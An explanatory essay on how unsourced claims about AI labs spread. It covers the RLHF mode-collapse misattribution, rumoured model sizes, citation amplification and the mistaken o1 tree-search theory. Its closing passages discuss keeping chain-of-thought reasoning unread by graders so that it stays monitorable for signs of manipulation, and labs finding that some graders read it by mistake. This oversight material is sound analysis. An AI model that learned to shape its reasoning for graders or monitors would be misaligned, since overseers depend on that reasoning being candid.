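In 2022 OpenAI sold access to several versions of GPT-3, including davinci, which had only been pretrained, and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had also fine-tuned to follow instructions. In early November, a researcher at Conjecture who writes as janus published a LessWrong post, now called *Mysteries of mode collapse*, about how strangely repetitive text-davinci-002 was.

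"Mode collapse" is an older term for a model repeatedly producing a few outputs when it should produce varied ones. When janus asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 said there is no one answer, in almost the same words each time, and it often gave its next word a probability above 99%. Asked for a random number between 0 and 100, text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97, while davinci's answers were spread fairly evenly. janus also rewrote the second sentence of an answer by hand, and the model still finished with exactly the same last sentence.

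The post's original title was "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". It was reasonable to suspect RLHF. Pretraining rewards a model for spreading its probability over all the words that might plausibly come next, whereas reinforcement learning rewards it for answers that score well, so it does less to preserve the alternatives. janus also knew of similar behaviour at OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who used to work there, had described a model that staff accidentally overtrained to write positive text. It ended up describing a wedding party whatever the prompt.

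These examples showed that RLHF could make a model repetitive, but not that OpenAI had used RLHF on text-davinci-002. Repetitive answers would show that only if they were much more likely after RLHF than after other kinds of fine-tuning, and janus had not made that comparison.

janus talked about the behaviour with dozens of people for months, always attributing it to RLHF, and nobody objected. The post thanks people at Conjecture, Anthropic and OpenAI for useful discussions, so a reader could easily have assumed that someone who knew how OpenAI trained the model had seen the claim and let it stand. janus later suspected having made the same mistake, by treating the silence of people who seemed to be in the know as confirmation. Many others shared the belief, and janus found it in tweets, articles and other forum posts.

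OpenAI had already published a hint that the belief was wrong. People assumed that text-davinci-002 was InstructGPT, a model OpenAI had described in a research paper on RLHF. But OpenAI's blog post on InstructGPT had a sidenote, which janus had overlooked, saying that the models OpenAI sold used a "similar but slightly different training method" that it would describe in a later publication.

On 19 November, less than two weeks after publishing the post, janus announced a correction. "Multiple credible sources" had told janus that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. janus found the sidenote the same day, but the sidenote alone would not have settled the question, because a slightly different method could still have been a version of RLHF.

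The correction was therefore a private claim too, and readers learned almost nothing about who the sources were or what they had seen, but it was right. OpenAI soon published an index of its models for researchers, which was online by 15 January 2023, when it was consulted for *Large Language Models (GPT) Struggle to Answer Multiple-Choice Questions about Code* (2023). According to the index, OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with a method it called FeedME, in which the model learned to imitate answers written by people and model-written answers that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. OpenAI had trained a newer model, text-davinci-003, with RLHF instead.

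Private testimony can dispel a folk belief as well as start one. If janus had waited for a full public source, the false title would have stayed up until the index appeared.

The index didn't completely rule out RLHF as a cause. When asked, Jan Leike of OpenAI said the model-written answers came from "a mix of previously trained models". If OpenAI had trained some of those with RLHF, text-davinci-002 might have learned their repetitiveness. OpenAI didn't say how it had trained the earlier models.

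### What happened with a model that did use RLHF

In March 2023, other researchers at Conjecture tried some of janus's prompts on text-davinci-003, which did not share the older model's strong preference for 97. They then measured how evenly each model spread its probability over the possible numbers, using two of janus's prompts and two new ones. They found that the model that had only been pretrained was not consistently more varied than the other two.

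The researchers also retested one of janus's examples, a story about a lawyer hired to represent a chatbot, in which text-davinci-002 had repeatedly made the lawyer walk out. When they gave the story to davinci, which OpenAI had not fine-tuned, the lawyer left in six of ten attempts. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they used a low temperature, which makes any model's output less varied.

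The researchers had themselves assumed that OpenAI made the two newer models from davinci, but commenters pointed out that the starting point was another model, code-davinci-002. janus had suspected this in a footnote four months earlier. The researchers added code-davinci-002 to their comparison and kept their main conclusion, but they lost the striking result that the pretrained model was the least varied of the three.

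Other commenters doubted that the experiments had measured the right thing. A model could vary its wording widely and still end every story at a wedding, and a test that looks at one word or number at a time would miss this. One commenter found text-davinci-003 much more stubborn than text-davinci-002 when asked for poetry. The experiments undermine the idea that RLHF is especially to blame for the collapse janus saw on the number prompts, but they don't show that RLHF preserves the variety of a model's output.

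The correction spread more slowly than the error. The Conjecture researchers noted that several posts written after it still connected mode collapse with RLHF based on janus's observations. Another author made the same connection, and a commenter had to point out that the observations were about supervised fine-tuning. This may be partly because janus changed the title and added a long notice at the top but left the rest of the post unchanged, asking readers to mentally replace "RLHF" with "mystery method". Anyone who follows a link to the middle of the post will still read that RLHF caused the behaviour.

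### How much silence should count

Silence has a likelihood ratio too. Suppose that 12 of the people who heard janus's claim knew how OpenAI had trained the model. If the claim had been true, none of them would have objected. If it was false, each had some chance *p* of saying so. When the listeners decide independently, the chance that all 12 stay silent about a false claim is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 12 times, so

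*likelihood ratio of silence = 1/(1 − p)¹²*

When *p* is 0.3, the chance of complete silence is 1.4%, and silence favours the belief by 72 to 1. When *p* is 0.05, the chance is 54%, and the ratio falls to 1.85 to 1.

| Chance that each person would correct a false claim | Likelihood ratio of 12 silences | Belief, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 72 | 97% |
| 10% | 3.5 | 60% |
| 5% | 1.85 | 44% |
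| 1% | 1.13 | 33% |

The value of *p* for janus's listeners is unknown, but it was probably low. To object, a listener had to notice that the conversation depended on the training method, feel free to discuss it, and think the correction worth making. If half of informed listeners would notice, half of those would feel free to speak, and a fifth of those would bother, *p* is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.05. Noticing may have been the hardest part. OpenAI had used the same human feedback for both methods, so a listener who knew about FeedME could have taken "RLHF" as a loose name for it and said nothing.

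Janus spoke to dozens of other people, but their silence adds little evidence. A listener who doesn't know how OpenAI trained the model will stay silent whether the claim is true or false, so her silence has a likelihood ratio of 1. With *p* at 0.05, janus would have needed 84 informed listeners to reach the 72 to 1 that 12 talkative ones would have provided.

The formula also assumes that the listeners decide independently whether to speak, but colleagues under one contract do not. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a confidentiality rule keeps all 12 quiet, and that otherwise each would correct a false claim with probability 0.3. The chance of silence about a false claim is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.014, or 0.507, and the ratio falls from 72 to just under 2. Adding more employees of the same company could not raise it above 2, because half the time the rule would keep them all quiet. Even a 10%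 chance of such a rule lowers the ratio from 72 to about 9.

An objection is much stronger evidence than silence. Suppose an informed person would object to a false claim 5% of the time and mistakenly object to a true one 0.5% of the time. An objection is then ten times as likely if the claim is false. Someone who was 90% sure that OpenAI had used RLHF should drop to 47% after hearing one. janus heard from several sources, although they may not have been independent.

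janus could also have asked. If one informed employee would correct a false claim 60% of the time when asked directly, and she lets the claim stand, the ratio is 1/0.4, or 2.5. That is more than the 1.85 from a dozen people who merely failed to interrupt. A direct question has a cost for the employee, since her refusal to answer could reveal something as well, but the person asking at least learns whether she considered the point.

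### ChatGPT's 20 billion parameters

False beliefs can also spread in writing, and beliefs about a model's size are a typical example. A model's size is its number of parameters, which are mostly the weights that training adjusts. OpenAI published that GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters but did not publish the size of the model behind ChatGPT.

On 26 October 2023, six Microsoft researchers posted *CODEFUSION* (Singh, Cambronero and colleagues, 2023), a paper about a small model that writes short programs. *CODEFUSION* compared the model with nine other systems in a table that included their sizes. The table listed gpt-3.5-turbo, a version of ChatGPT, at 20 billion parameters and cited no source for the number.

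Readers noticed the number at once. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI, so its researchers might well have had inside information. The Decoder's *GPT-3.5 might be a strong example of the efficiency potential* called the number a "leak", in quotation marks, and inferred that OpenAI had presumably compressed GPT-3 heavily to make it cheaper and faster. In the comments on *CodeFusion*'s page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, one person reported the number as the paper's finding. Another wondered whether it was a typo, because it would be big news if true.

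The researchers withdrew the paper from the preprint server on 30 October. Their notice called the number "inappropriately sourced conjecture". They had no direct knowledge of ChatGPT's size and had relied entirely on one article, which they had not cited, so readers who took the number for inside information from the partnership were mistaken. SomeOddCodeGuy, in *Clearing up confusion*, followed the link in the notice to a Forbes piece from February 2023, which says in passing that ChatGPT has 20 billion parameters and GPT-3 has 175 billion. The piece came out before OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo, the model in Microsoft's table, so it was describing an earlier product.

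Singh and colleagues published the paper that December at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. The blogger xdots (2023) reported on 8 November that the copy on Microsoft's website gave ChatGPT's size as "Unknown". The conference version probably has the same correction. In its abstract, Singh and colleagues still describe the larger systems as having 350 million to 175 billion parameters, a range that does not depend on the 20 billion figure.

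The paper's argument did not depend on ChatGPT's exact parameter count. The researchers wanted to show that a model with 75 million parameters could compete with much larger ones, and ChatGPT would be more than 250 times as large even at 20 billion. Reviewers would have had little reason to check that figure in the table, although it was the part that most interested outsiders.

The top of the range in the abstract has a similar weakness. It comes from text-davinci-003, the model trained with RLHF, which the table listed at 175 billion parameters with a citation to OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3. That paper long predates text-davinci-003, so it can't establish the newer model's size. The number may be correct, since the model belongs to the same family. But people check the numbers that surprise them, and everyone expected 175 billion, so it drew none of the attention that the 20 billion figure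 did.

Other authors had also been giving ChatGPT the same size as GPT-3. CSET's *Techniques to Make Large Language Models Smaller*, an explainer from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, puts the models behind ChatGPT at 175 billion parameters or more. *Opportunities for Retrieval and Tool Augmented Large Language Models in Scientific Facilities*, published in December 2023, weeks after Microsoft's researchers had withdrawn their number, gives 175 billion for GPT-3.5 Turbo as fact. *Assessing the Code Clone Detection Capability of Large Language Models* (2024) credits the GPT-3 paper with introducing GPT-3.5 at that size. This looks like a slip, because the next paragraph presents GPT-3.5 as a later refinement, but anyone who copies the sentence will also copy a citation that makes the figure look well sourced.

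At the other extreme, RMIT University's *ChatGPT*, a page of expert comment, says the model has 117 million parameters and is light enough for ordinary devices. The number may have come from OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, which was that size. The published sizes for ChatGPT therefore differ by a factor of about 1,500.

### The size of GPT-4

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size. Its March 2023 technical report, quoted on the reference page *GPT-4*, gives "no further details about the architecture (including model size)" and cites competition and safety as the reasons.

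Guesses about GPT-4's size appeared within weeks of its release. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) made two estimates from published research on how performance improves with size. If GPT-4 was a single network of the usual kind, it would have about 17 trillion parameters. If it was a mixture of experts, in which only some parts of the network process each word, about 1.1 trillion seemed more realistic. The paper favoured the smaller number but called it speculation, and it showed the reasoning so that readers who disagreed with a step could redo the estimate. In April, Romero's *Size Doesn't Matter* (2023) repeated rumours of 1 trillion and noted that the size was officially undisclosed.

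A much larger number was also in circulation. *Enhancing Neural Machine Translation of Low-Resource Languages* (2024) acknowledges that OpenAI had not disclosed the size, then reports an estimate of around 100 trillion from a blog post by AX Semantics, a company that sells text-generation software. *adaptMLLM* (2024), which appeared in the same month, contains almost the same sentence. Both papers rely on one author's reading of the same blog post, but someone looking for support for the number would find two scholarly papers.

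The estimate of GPT-4's size that lasted was about 1.8 trillion parameters. In its story on the Microsoft paper, The Decoder described it as a rumour about a mixture of 16 expert networks with some 111 billion parameters each. A few months earlier, in June 2023, George Hotz of Comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance systems, had described a different design with almost the same total: eight experts of 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion. Soumith Chintala of Meta had backed him up. Both are well-known engineers, but neither of their companies made GPT-4. They may have had good sources at OpenAI, or they may have heard the same rumour, in which case they were not independent sources.

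Scientific papers then repeated the number. *MEDEC* (2024), a set of test questions about errors in medical notes, lists GPT-4 at about 1.76 trillion parameters. It also gives sizes for several other closed models, including about 200 billion for GPT-4o and 175 billion for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper says the estimates were collected from public articles and that its authors "cannot vouch for their accuracy". *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a study of how to design data centres, gives 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers with 16 experts. It also notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the size, but it cites four references for the estimate. Four references look like more evidence than one, even if they all lead back to the same rumour.

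*Scaling Intelligence* then models GPT-4 with this design. Its calculations can be useful even if GPT-4 has a different design, because they show what kind of data centre would suit a network like the one described. But a company could rely on them to estimate what OpenAI spends on running GPT-4 only if the rumour is true.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have confirmed any of these numbers. The 1.8 trillion figure could easily be right. The claim includes details about layers and experts that someone with inside access could know, and the figure is reasonably close to the 1.1 trillion that outsiders derived in March 2023 without those details. But people can copy a detailed rumour as accurately as a detailed fact, so its repetition in many papers shouldn't make anyone more confident than the first report did.

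### How citation creates authority

In 2009 the neurologist Steven Greenberg published *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, a study in the *BMJ* of how this happens in medicine. Many researchers believed that in patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease, the muscles produce beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein damages the muscles. Greenberg collected every English-language paper he could find in the PubMed database that addressed the belief, and mapped which papers cited which.

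The map contained 242 papers joined by 675 citations. He counted 220,553 paths that supported the belief, where a path is a chain leading from one paper through the papers it cites. The number of paths grows much faster than the amount of evidence. For example, if 15 papers fall into five groups of three, and each paper outside the oldest group cites all three in the group before it, 36 citations create 243 paths from the newest group to the oldest. If the three oldest papers all rely on one magazine article, all 243 paths depend on that article.

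Greenberg found three kinds of distortion, which he called citation bias, amplification and invention. In citation bias, authors mostly cited evidence that supported the belief. Among the early papers that reported their own data, four supported the belief and received 94% of the citations, while six that weakened or contradicted it received 6%. Amplification was the growth of support through papers that contained no new data, such as reviews. Invention included turning a hypothesis into a fact merely by citing it. Researchers had also repeated the belief in grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, sometimes to justify their funding requests.

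Claims about model sizes have spread through both amplification and invention. The 1.8 trillion figure is a case of amplification, because none of the papers that repeat it measured anything. The 175 billion figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a case of invention. *MEDEC* printed it beside a clear warning, but within a year *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025), a paper on the same medical task, described Claude 3.5 Sonnet as "a ~175B parameter model" without any warning. The later paper may have taken the number from *MEDEC* or from one of the articles *MEDEC* used. It also places Claude among the compact models in its comparison, although 175 billion was the size of the largest GPT-3.

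Citation bias fits less well. The researchers Greenberg studied ignored experiments that contradicted them, whereas an author writing about the size of GPT-4 has no experiments to consult. This makes folk beliefs about labs harder to correct than the belief about muscle. A doubtful neurologist could go back to the ten early papers and compare their data, but a reader can trace the 100 trillion figure only as far as a company's blog and the 20 billion figure only as far as Forbes.

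### When everyone reasons sensibly

Carelessness is much of the reason unsourced beliefs about labs come to be taken as fact, but a field can settle on a false belief even if every author reasons well. Economists call this an information cascade. It begins when people can see what others concluded but not what evidence they had.

Suppose researchers want to know whether a lab uses a certain training method, and at the outset both answers are equally likely. Each has a private hint that is right 70% of the time. They publish their conclusions one after another without mentioning the hints. The first follows her hint. The second can infer her hint from her conclusion. If his own hint agrees, he reaches the same conclusion, and if it doesn't, the evidence is balanced and he follows his own.

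If the first two researchers agree, the third should side with them even if her own hint points the other way, because two hints outweigh one. Readers therefore can't infer her hint from her paper. The fourth researcher is then in the same position as she was, so everyone from then on repeats the conclusion. If the first two disagree, their hints cancel out and the process starts again with the next pair.

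The first two researchers are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. The field therefore ends up with the wrong answer 9 times out of 58, or about 16% of the time. By then a hundred papers may agree, but all except two could be repeating earlier papers. If the hundred researchers had published their hints instead, a majority of the hints would have pointed to the wrong answer less than once in 10,000 times.

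Real beliefs about labs are probably even less well founded than this. Most authors who give a size for GPT-4 have no evidence of their own, so they have no basis for disagreeing with others. But a cascade rests on so little evidence that a small amount of new evidence can end it. janus's sources ended one about text-davinci-002, at least among the people who read the correction, because they shared what they knew instead of deferring to the apparent consensus. A research group that acts on such a belief before anyone corrects it can suffer far more harm than an embarrassing title.

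An author who needs a closed model's size can avoid repeating a rumour as fact by tracing the references back as far as they go and citing the last source. "OpenAI has not disclosed the size, and a rumour from 2023 puts it at 1.8 trillion parameters" is less impressive than four references, but it shows readers how much evidence there is. New measurements would help more. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) aims to estimate the size of closed models from how many facts they can recall. This works only if facts take up a fairly predictable amount of room in a network, an assumption other researchers can test on open models whose sizes are public.

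## Research built on a wrong guess about OpenAI's o1

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model it had kept private for about ten months, and published very little about how it worked. Many outsiders believed that o1 explored a tree of possible reasoning steps and that OpenAI had trained it by rewarding each good step. Several research groups built systems that way. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that did about as well as o1 on a hard maths competition, after trying both techniques and dropping them.

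### Outcome rewards, process rewards and tree search

Sasha Rush and Daniel Ritter, in *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, a set of lecture slides from late 2024, use a problem about fruit. Three baskets each hold 9 apples, 15 oranges and 14 bananas, and a fourth holds two fewer of each. How many pieces of fruit are there? A model might reason like this:

1. Each of the first three baskets holds 9 + 15 + 14 = 38.
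2. Together they hold 3 × 38 = 114.
3. The fourth holds 7 + 13 + 12 = 32.
4. The total is 114 + 32 = 146.

An *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer, so 146 earns 1 and anything else earns 0. Suppose the model subtracts 2 from the fourth basket once instead of three times, gets 36, and finishes with 150. It earns 0, although its first two steps were right. If it makes the same mistake and then also adds 114 and 36 incorrectly, it may get 146 by luck and earn 1.

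A *process reward* scores each step. The attempt that ended in 150 would get 1, 1, 0 and 1, because the last sum is correct for the numbers in it. The lucky attempt would get 1, 1, 0 and 0. These scores give much more information about where an attempt went wrong, but people have to label the steps, or the lab has to train a second model, called a process reward model, to score them.

In *tree search*, after step 2, the model writes several candidates for step 3, such as 36 and 32. A program scores the candidates, continues from a promising one, and can return to the others later. The program can score a step without a process reward model by having the model finish the problem from that step several times and counting how often the answer is right.

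AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, used a version called Monte Carlo tree search, which also favours steps it has rarely tried. At each point it picks the step with the highest value of

*w/n + α√(ln N / n)*

Here *n* is the number of tries from that step, *w* is how many of them succeeded, *N* is the total number of tries from all the candidates, and *α* sets how strongly the search favors steps it has tried less. Suppose nine of ten tries from 32 succeeded and the only try from 36 failed. With *α* at 1, 32 scores 1.39 and 36 scores 1.55, so the search tries 36 again. If that try also fails, 36's score falls to 1.11 and the search goes back to 32.

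A lab can use tree search while training a model, while the model answers users, or both. Without tree search, the model writes a single chain of thought. That chain may still contain "wait, that's wrong" followed by a new attempt, so it can look like the record of a search even though no program explored separate branches.

### Where the search theory came from

According to a leak during OpenAI's leadership turmoil in November 2023, a new model called Q* could solve certain maths problems given enough computing power. Nathan Lambert, who works on open language models, thought Q* was a way to find good reasoning by searching a tree. Neither trees nor scores for reasoning steps appear in the sentence he quotes from the leak.

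Most of the other hints were public. OpenAI had published research on process rewards. Noam Brown, known for poker programs that relied on search, had joined the company and reportedly led a team working on search. Rush and Ritter quote him saying that he and other researchers hadn't known how much difference scaling up search would make, but he was talking about poker. The investment firm Sequoia Capital hosted an interview titled *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Its page for the interview describes o1 as the most general merger so far of language models with AlphaGo-style reinforcement learning, and a reader could easily attribute Sequoia's description to the guests.

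The most influential hint was a pair of charts in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that announced o1. They show o1's accuracy on AIME, an American maths competition, rising with the computing power used to train it and to answer questions. Each doubling of computing power raises accuracy by roughly the same amount. ARC Prize, which runs a well-known reasoning test, noted in *OpenAI o1 results* that brute-force search produces similar curves.

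Lambert gave his first reading that September in *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, published in his newsletter, Interconnects. He thought the second chart implied that OpenAI could adjust the computing power, for example by changing the number of candidate steps. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1-preview, an early version, but Lambert doubted that the model was larger than GPT-4o. He guessed that the extra money paid for writing and rating several candidates at each step, and he suspected that OpenAI had trained the model with process rewards. He called parts of this a guess, but elsewhere he wrote flatly that o1 "is doing an online search for the user".

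An OpenAI representative had already told developers that o1 was a "model" and "not a system". Lambert reported the remark but thought it might not be the whole story. A reader later commented that they had believed OpenAI and concluded that o1 wrote a single chain of thought, until Lambert's early posts, which were an outsider's inference, convinced them that search was very possible.

Sources whose readers were unlikely to question the guess soon repeated it as fact. IESE's *Chain of Thought Reasoning, the New LLM Breakthrough*, a business school's blog post from November 2024, calls scaled-up search the key difference in o1. But it uses "search" for any computing done while the model answers, which would include writing one long chain of thought. *Primers • OpenAI o1*, a study guide, describes o1's "search traces" and compares them with the data AlphaGo produced through tree search, so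 people could agree that o1 "searched" while meaning quite different things.

### Four hypotheses and a change of mind

Rush and Ritter considered four ways OpenAI might have trained o1.

| Hypothesis | How training would work | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | Write many chains and train on those with right answers | Simple, and had worked before | No evidence that it teaches planning or correction |
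| Process rewards | Use scores for steps to guide the attempts, then train on the successful ones | Guidance on steps is effective | May not be enough for planning |
| Search, as in AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor | Search for solutions, then train the model and its guide on the results | A major success in games | Costly and complex, and "OpenAI comments / rumors" |
| Learning to correct | Find a correction to a failed chain and train on the whole text | Teaches correction and needs only one model afterwards | Complex training and little evidence |

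The slides list three kinds of source: conversations with experts, published papers and rumours from social media. One objection to search cites "OpenAI comments / rumors" without separating on-record remarks from gossip, so a reader can't tell how much weight it deserves. It does suggest that some of the unattributable talk was evidence against search, although the public chart pointed towards it.

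Rush and Ritter thank 21 people for their help, including Lambert, so their slides and his posts were not independent sources. *o1 a technical primer*, written for an AI safety forum, then used the four hypotheses to discuss whether models like o1 might lead to self-improving AI.

Lambert changed his mind in December 2024, after watching Rush's lecture. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, he explained how OpenAI could have built o1 without tree search or rewards for individual steps. To produce the second chart, OpenAI could have asked o1 each question many times, grouped the answers by length and plotted the average score for each group. If longer answers to the same question were more often right, the curve would rise even if OpenAI had no way to control answer length. Each group would need enough answers to every question, because otherwise the long answers would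 come mostly from the hard questions.

He also had some evidence from his own work. When he and his colleagues kept training the open model Tülu 3 on outcome rewards longer than was useful, it began writing phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times in a chain of thought. He now answered no when asked whether OpenAI had used Monte Carlo tree search in training.

He reports no new information from inside OpenAI. If the same charts and remarks fit both theories this well, they were never strong evidence for one over the other, and his first post gave them too much weight. Published examples of o1's reasoning were no more decisive. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that they resembled text generated with a process like Monte Carlo tree search. But OpenAI could have got such text by training o1 on written-out searches, or o1 could have learned to produce it from outcome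 rewards alone.

Lambert kept part of his first theory. He still thought OpenAI had other models judge some of the intermediate reasoning when a final answer was wrong, which he considered close in spirit to process rewards. The word "psyop" in his title goes further than his evidence. OpenAI would have benefited if competitors had pursued the wrong method, but its announcement never claimed that o1 used tree search, and its representative had given developers a fairly good reason to doubt that it did.

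### The replications

*From Chaos to Order* (2025) cites nine attempts to reproduce o1's style of reasoning, six of which used some form of tree search. The list is not exhaustive, but it suggests that the approach was popular.

One of the six came from a team led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which started work when OpenAI announced o1. *O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the team's first four weeks. Their main attempt combined a process reward model with trees of reasoning steps. They turned the trees into long texts that kept the wrong turns and the corrections, and fine-tuned a model on 327 examples. On a standard set of 500 maths problems, it scored about 8 percentage points higher than a model trained only on direct solutions.

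Qin and colleagues said they weren't trying to match o1's performance, but they believed they had "successfully decoded" the most important part of its technology. Their experiment couldn't show that, because a method can improve a small model whether or not OpenAI used it.

In November 2024, a team at Renmin University of China described a fuller search system in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Reward-guided Tree Search* (Jiang, Chen et al., 2024). The team observed that most efforts to discover how o1 worked had imitated AlphaGo, and that none had reached o1's level. In their system, one model proposed steps, a second scored them, and a program chose where to search next. They trained the scoring model on whole solutions because labels for individual steps are very hard to get, and found that it could also judge steps to some extent. They reported significant improvements on four sets of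 maths problems.

Within weeks, the same team wrote in *Imitate, Explore, and Self-Improve* (Min, Chen and colleagues, 2024) that their earlier framework "might not be the correct path" to a system like o1. The scoring model didn't carry over well to other subjects, the search was too slow for practical use, and they couldn't get the model to keep improving with more training.

Min and colleagues had also seen new evidence. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, but two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, had released models whose full reasoning outsiders could read. The group now guessed that o1 wrote its reasoning and answer in one pass, without a tree. They fine-tuned a model on 3,900 examples from the two Chinese systems, and its performance approached that of some commercial reasoning models. Their account of o1 was still a guess, but other researchers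 could check the fine-tuning result without knowing what OpenAI had done.

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University published *Scaling of Search and Learning*, a roadmap for reproducing o1 that still treated search as one of four key components.

### What DeepSeek tried and dropped

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning on maths, programming and logic problems. It rewarded the model for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning between set markers, but not for the content of the reasoning.

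For each problem, R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts. DeepSeek compared the reward *r* for each attempt with the rewards for the whole group:

*advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards*

If four of the 16 attempts are right and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes all the text in the right attempts more likely and all the text in the wrong ones less likely. This also makes careless steps in lucky attempts more likely, but over many attempts careless steps appear more often in failures.

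R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. OpenAI had reported 74% for o1 with one answer per problem. The second model, R1, went through further stages of training and scored 79.8%, compared with 79.2% for o1.

DeepSeek also described two approaches that had failed early in the project, one of which was using process reward models. It gave three reasons for dropping them. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. The model being trained also learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and retraining the reward model takes more computing power and complicates the process. DeepSeek did find process reward models useful for choosing among finished answers and for guiding a search.

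DeepSeek had tried Monte Carlo tree search because of AlphaGo's success. But text has far more possible continuations than a chess position has moves. When DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each branch, the model could get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also depended on a second model to judge unfinished reasoning, and DeepSeek found it hard to train that model well enough for the system to keep improving.

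These explanations come from one company, which gives no scores for the failed attempts. DeepSeek warns that its experience doesn't rule out either approach as a way to produce a good reasoning model. Still, few companies publish their failures. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) uses R1 as a case study of how research ideas develop, and can trace the abandoned ones only because DeepSeek recorded its reasons for abandoning them.

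As noted earlier, a claim about grading may be true of one stage of training and false of another, and the full recipe for R1 is an example. For maths, DeepSeek graded the final answer. For helpfulness, it graded only the final summary, but for harmlessness it graded the reasoning too. It also rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language.

### What this says about o1

R1 showed that a lab could match o1 on this competition without tree search or process rewards. This didn't establish how OpenAI had trained o1, because different methods can produce the same score. But many people had believed that o1 used search partly because they doubted that anything simpler could work so well, and R1's result removed that reason.

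R1 might have benefited from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek admits that its pretraining data included web pages with many answers those models had written, although it says it didn't include them deliberately. To test whether reinforcement learning could work without any exposure to o1, DeepSeek applied it to a small maths model that Qwen had released in August 2024, before o1 came out. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Qwen's own fine-tuned version. That is far below R1's score, but the gain can't have come from copying o1.

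The wording of OpenAI's announcement also makes it unlikely that the two charts show o1 choosing among many finished answers. The charts are for single answers. OpenAI separately reported that accuracy on AIME rose from 74% to 93% when it generated 1,000 answers to each problem and ranked them with a learned scoring function, so it did have a model that could judge answers. The charts could still reflect a search inside one answer, since that would count as a single answer.

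OpenAI said it could not train "any policy compliance or user preferences" onto the chain of thought if people were to be able to monitor a model's reasoning for signs of manipulation. That would rule out rewarding the reasoning for sounding polite, but not for getting the arithmetic right. In a video that Rush and Ritter quote, OpenAI described an "Aha!" moment when a model trained by reinforcement learning on its own chains did better than one trained on chains written by people. That fits well with rewarding outcomes, but it doesn't exclude rewarding individual steps.

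These statements, especially the remark that o1 was "not a system", make it very doubtful that o1 ran tree search during ordinary use. They leave open whether OpenAI scored any steps during training. The practical guess, that outsiders would need search or process rewards to get results like o1's, was clearly wrong.

### How much the guess cost

Nobody can say how many months researchers wasted on the search theory, because some groups would have tried search anyway. DeepSeek cites AlphaGo, the most famous success of reinforcement learning, rather than rumours about o1, as the inspiration for its own failed attempt. Jiang and colleagues were explicitly responding to o1, but they also learned from their experiments why their system was hard to extend.

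Search also had some advantages for a university group. DeepSeek's first experiments with plain reinforcement learning used models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which consistently failed to improve much on AIME. The method started to work well when the company moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more. Jiang and colleagues used a model with 8 billion parameters. If they had tested outcome rewards first, they might have got a poor result and wrongly concluded that o1 must need something else.

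Small models learned more from copying a reasoning model's outputs than from reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on examples written by R1 scored 72.6% on AIME, while one it trained by large-scale reinforcement learning scored 47.0%. The Renmin team's second approach, which also relied on copying, was therefore a good use of a limited budget, even though it depended on another lab having already trained a reasoning model.

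Parts of the search work are also still useful. Qin and colleagues turned their search trees into texts that taught a model to notice and correct mistakes, which is valuable however o1 learned to do it. DeepSeek says that tree search or voting can complement R1's long reasoning, and choosing R1's most common answer from many attempts raised its AIME score from 79.8% to 86.7%.

In September 2025, *DeepSearch* put Monte Carlo tree search back into training with checkable answers. It divides the reasoning into chunks of 256 tokens, which limits a 16,384-token answer to about 64 branching points. The choice of 256 came from comparing four chunk sizes, so it doesn't depend on whether OpenAI used tree search.

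## When the insiders do not know either

The researchers who guessed wrong about o1 had never seen OpenAI's training code, but even honest employees who work on such code can be wrong about it. Anthropic and OpenAI had each said that they avoided training their models on the chain of thought, a more general version of what the researcher's friend said at dinner. In 2026, each company found that some of its graders had been reading the chain of thought by mistake.

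### Intention, policy and code

Suppose the friend's lab trains its model in 500 *environments*, each a set of tasks with code that presents them to the model and grades its attempts. The staff want to keep the model's reasoning out of the grading, and the lab has a rule requiring this. In 499 environments, the code removes the reasoning before passing an attempt to the grader. In the last one, a programmer forgot that step, so the grader receives everything the model wrote. The model still gets better at its tasks and no program crashes, so nobody looks for a mistake.

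If the researcher asks the friend whether her lab grades reasoning, the friend will say no. She is right about the lab's policy and her colleagues' intentions, but wrong about what the code did. A more senior source wouldn't help, because the person who wrote the rule would give the same answer. To find out, someone has to read the text that the code sent to the graders.

### Why it matters what the grader reads

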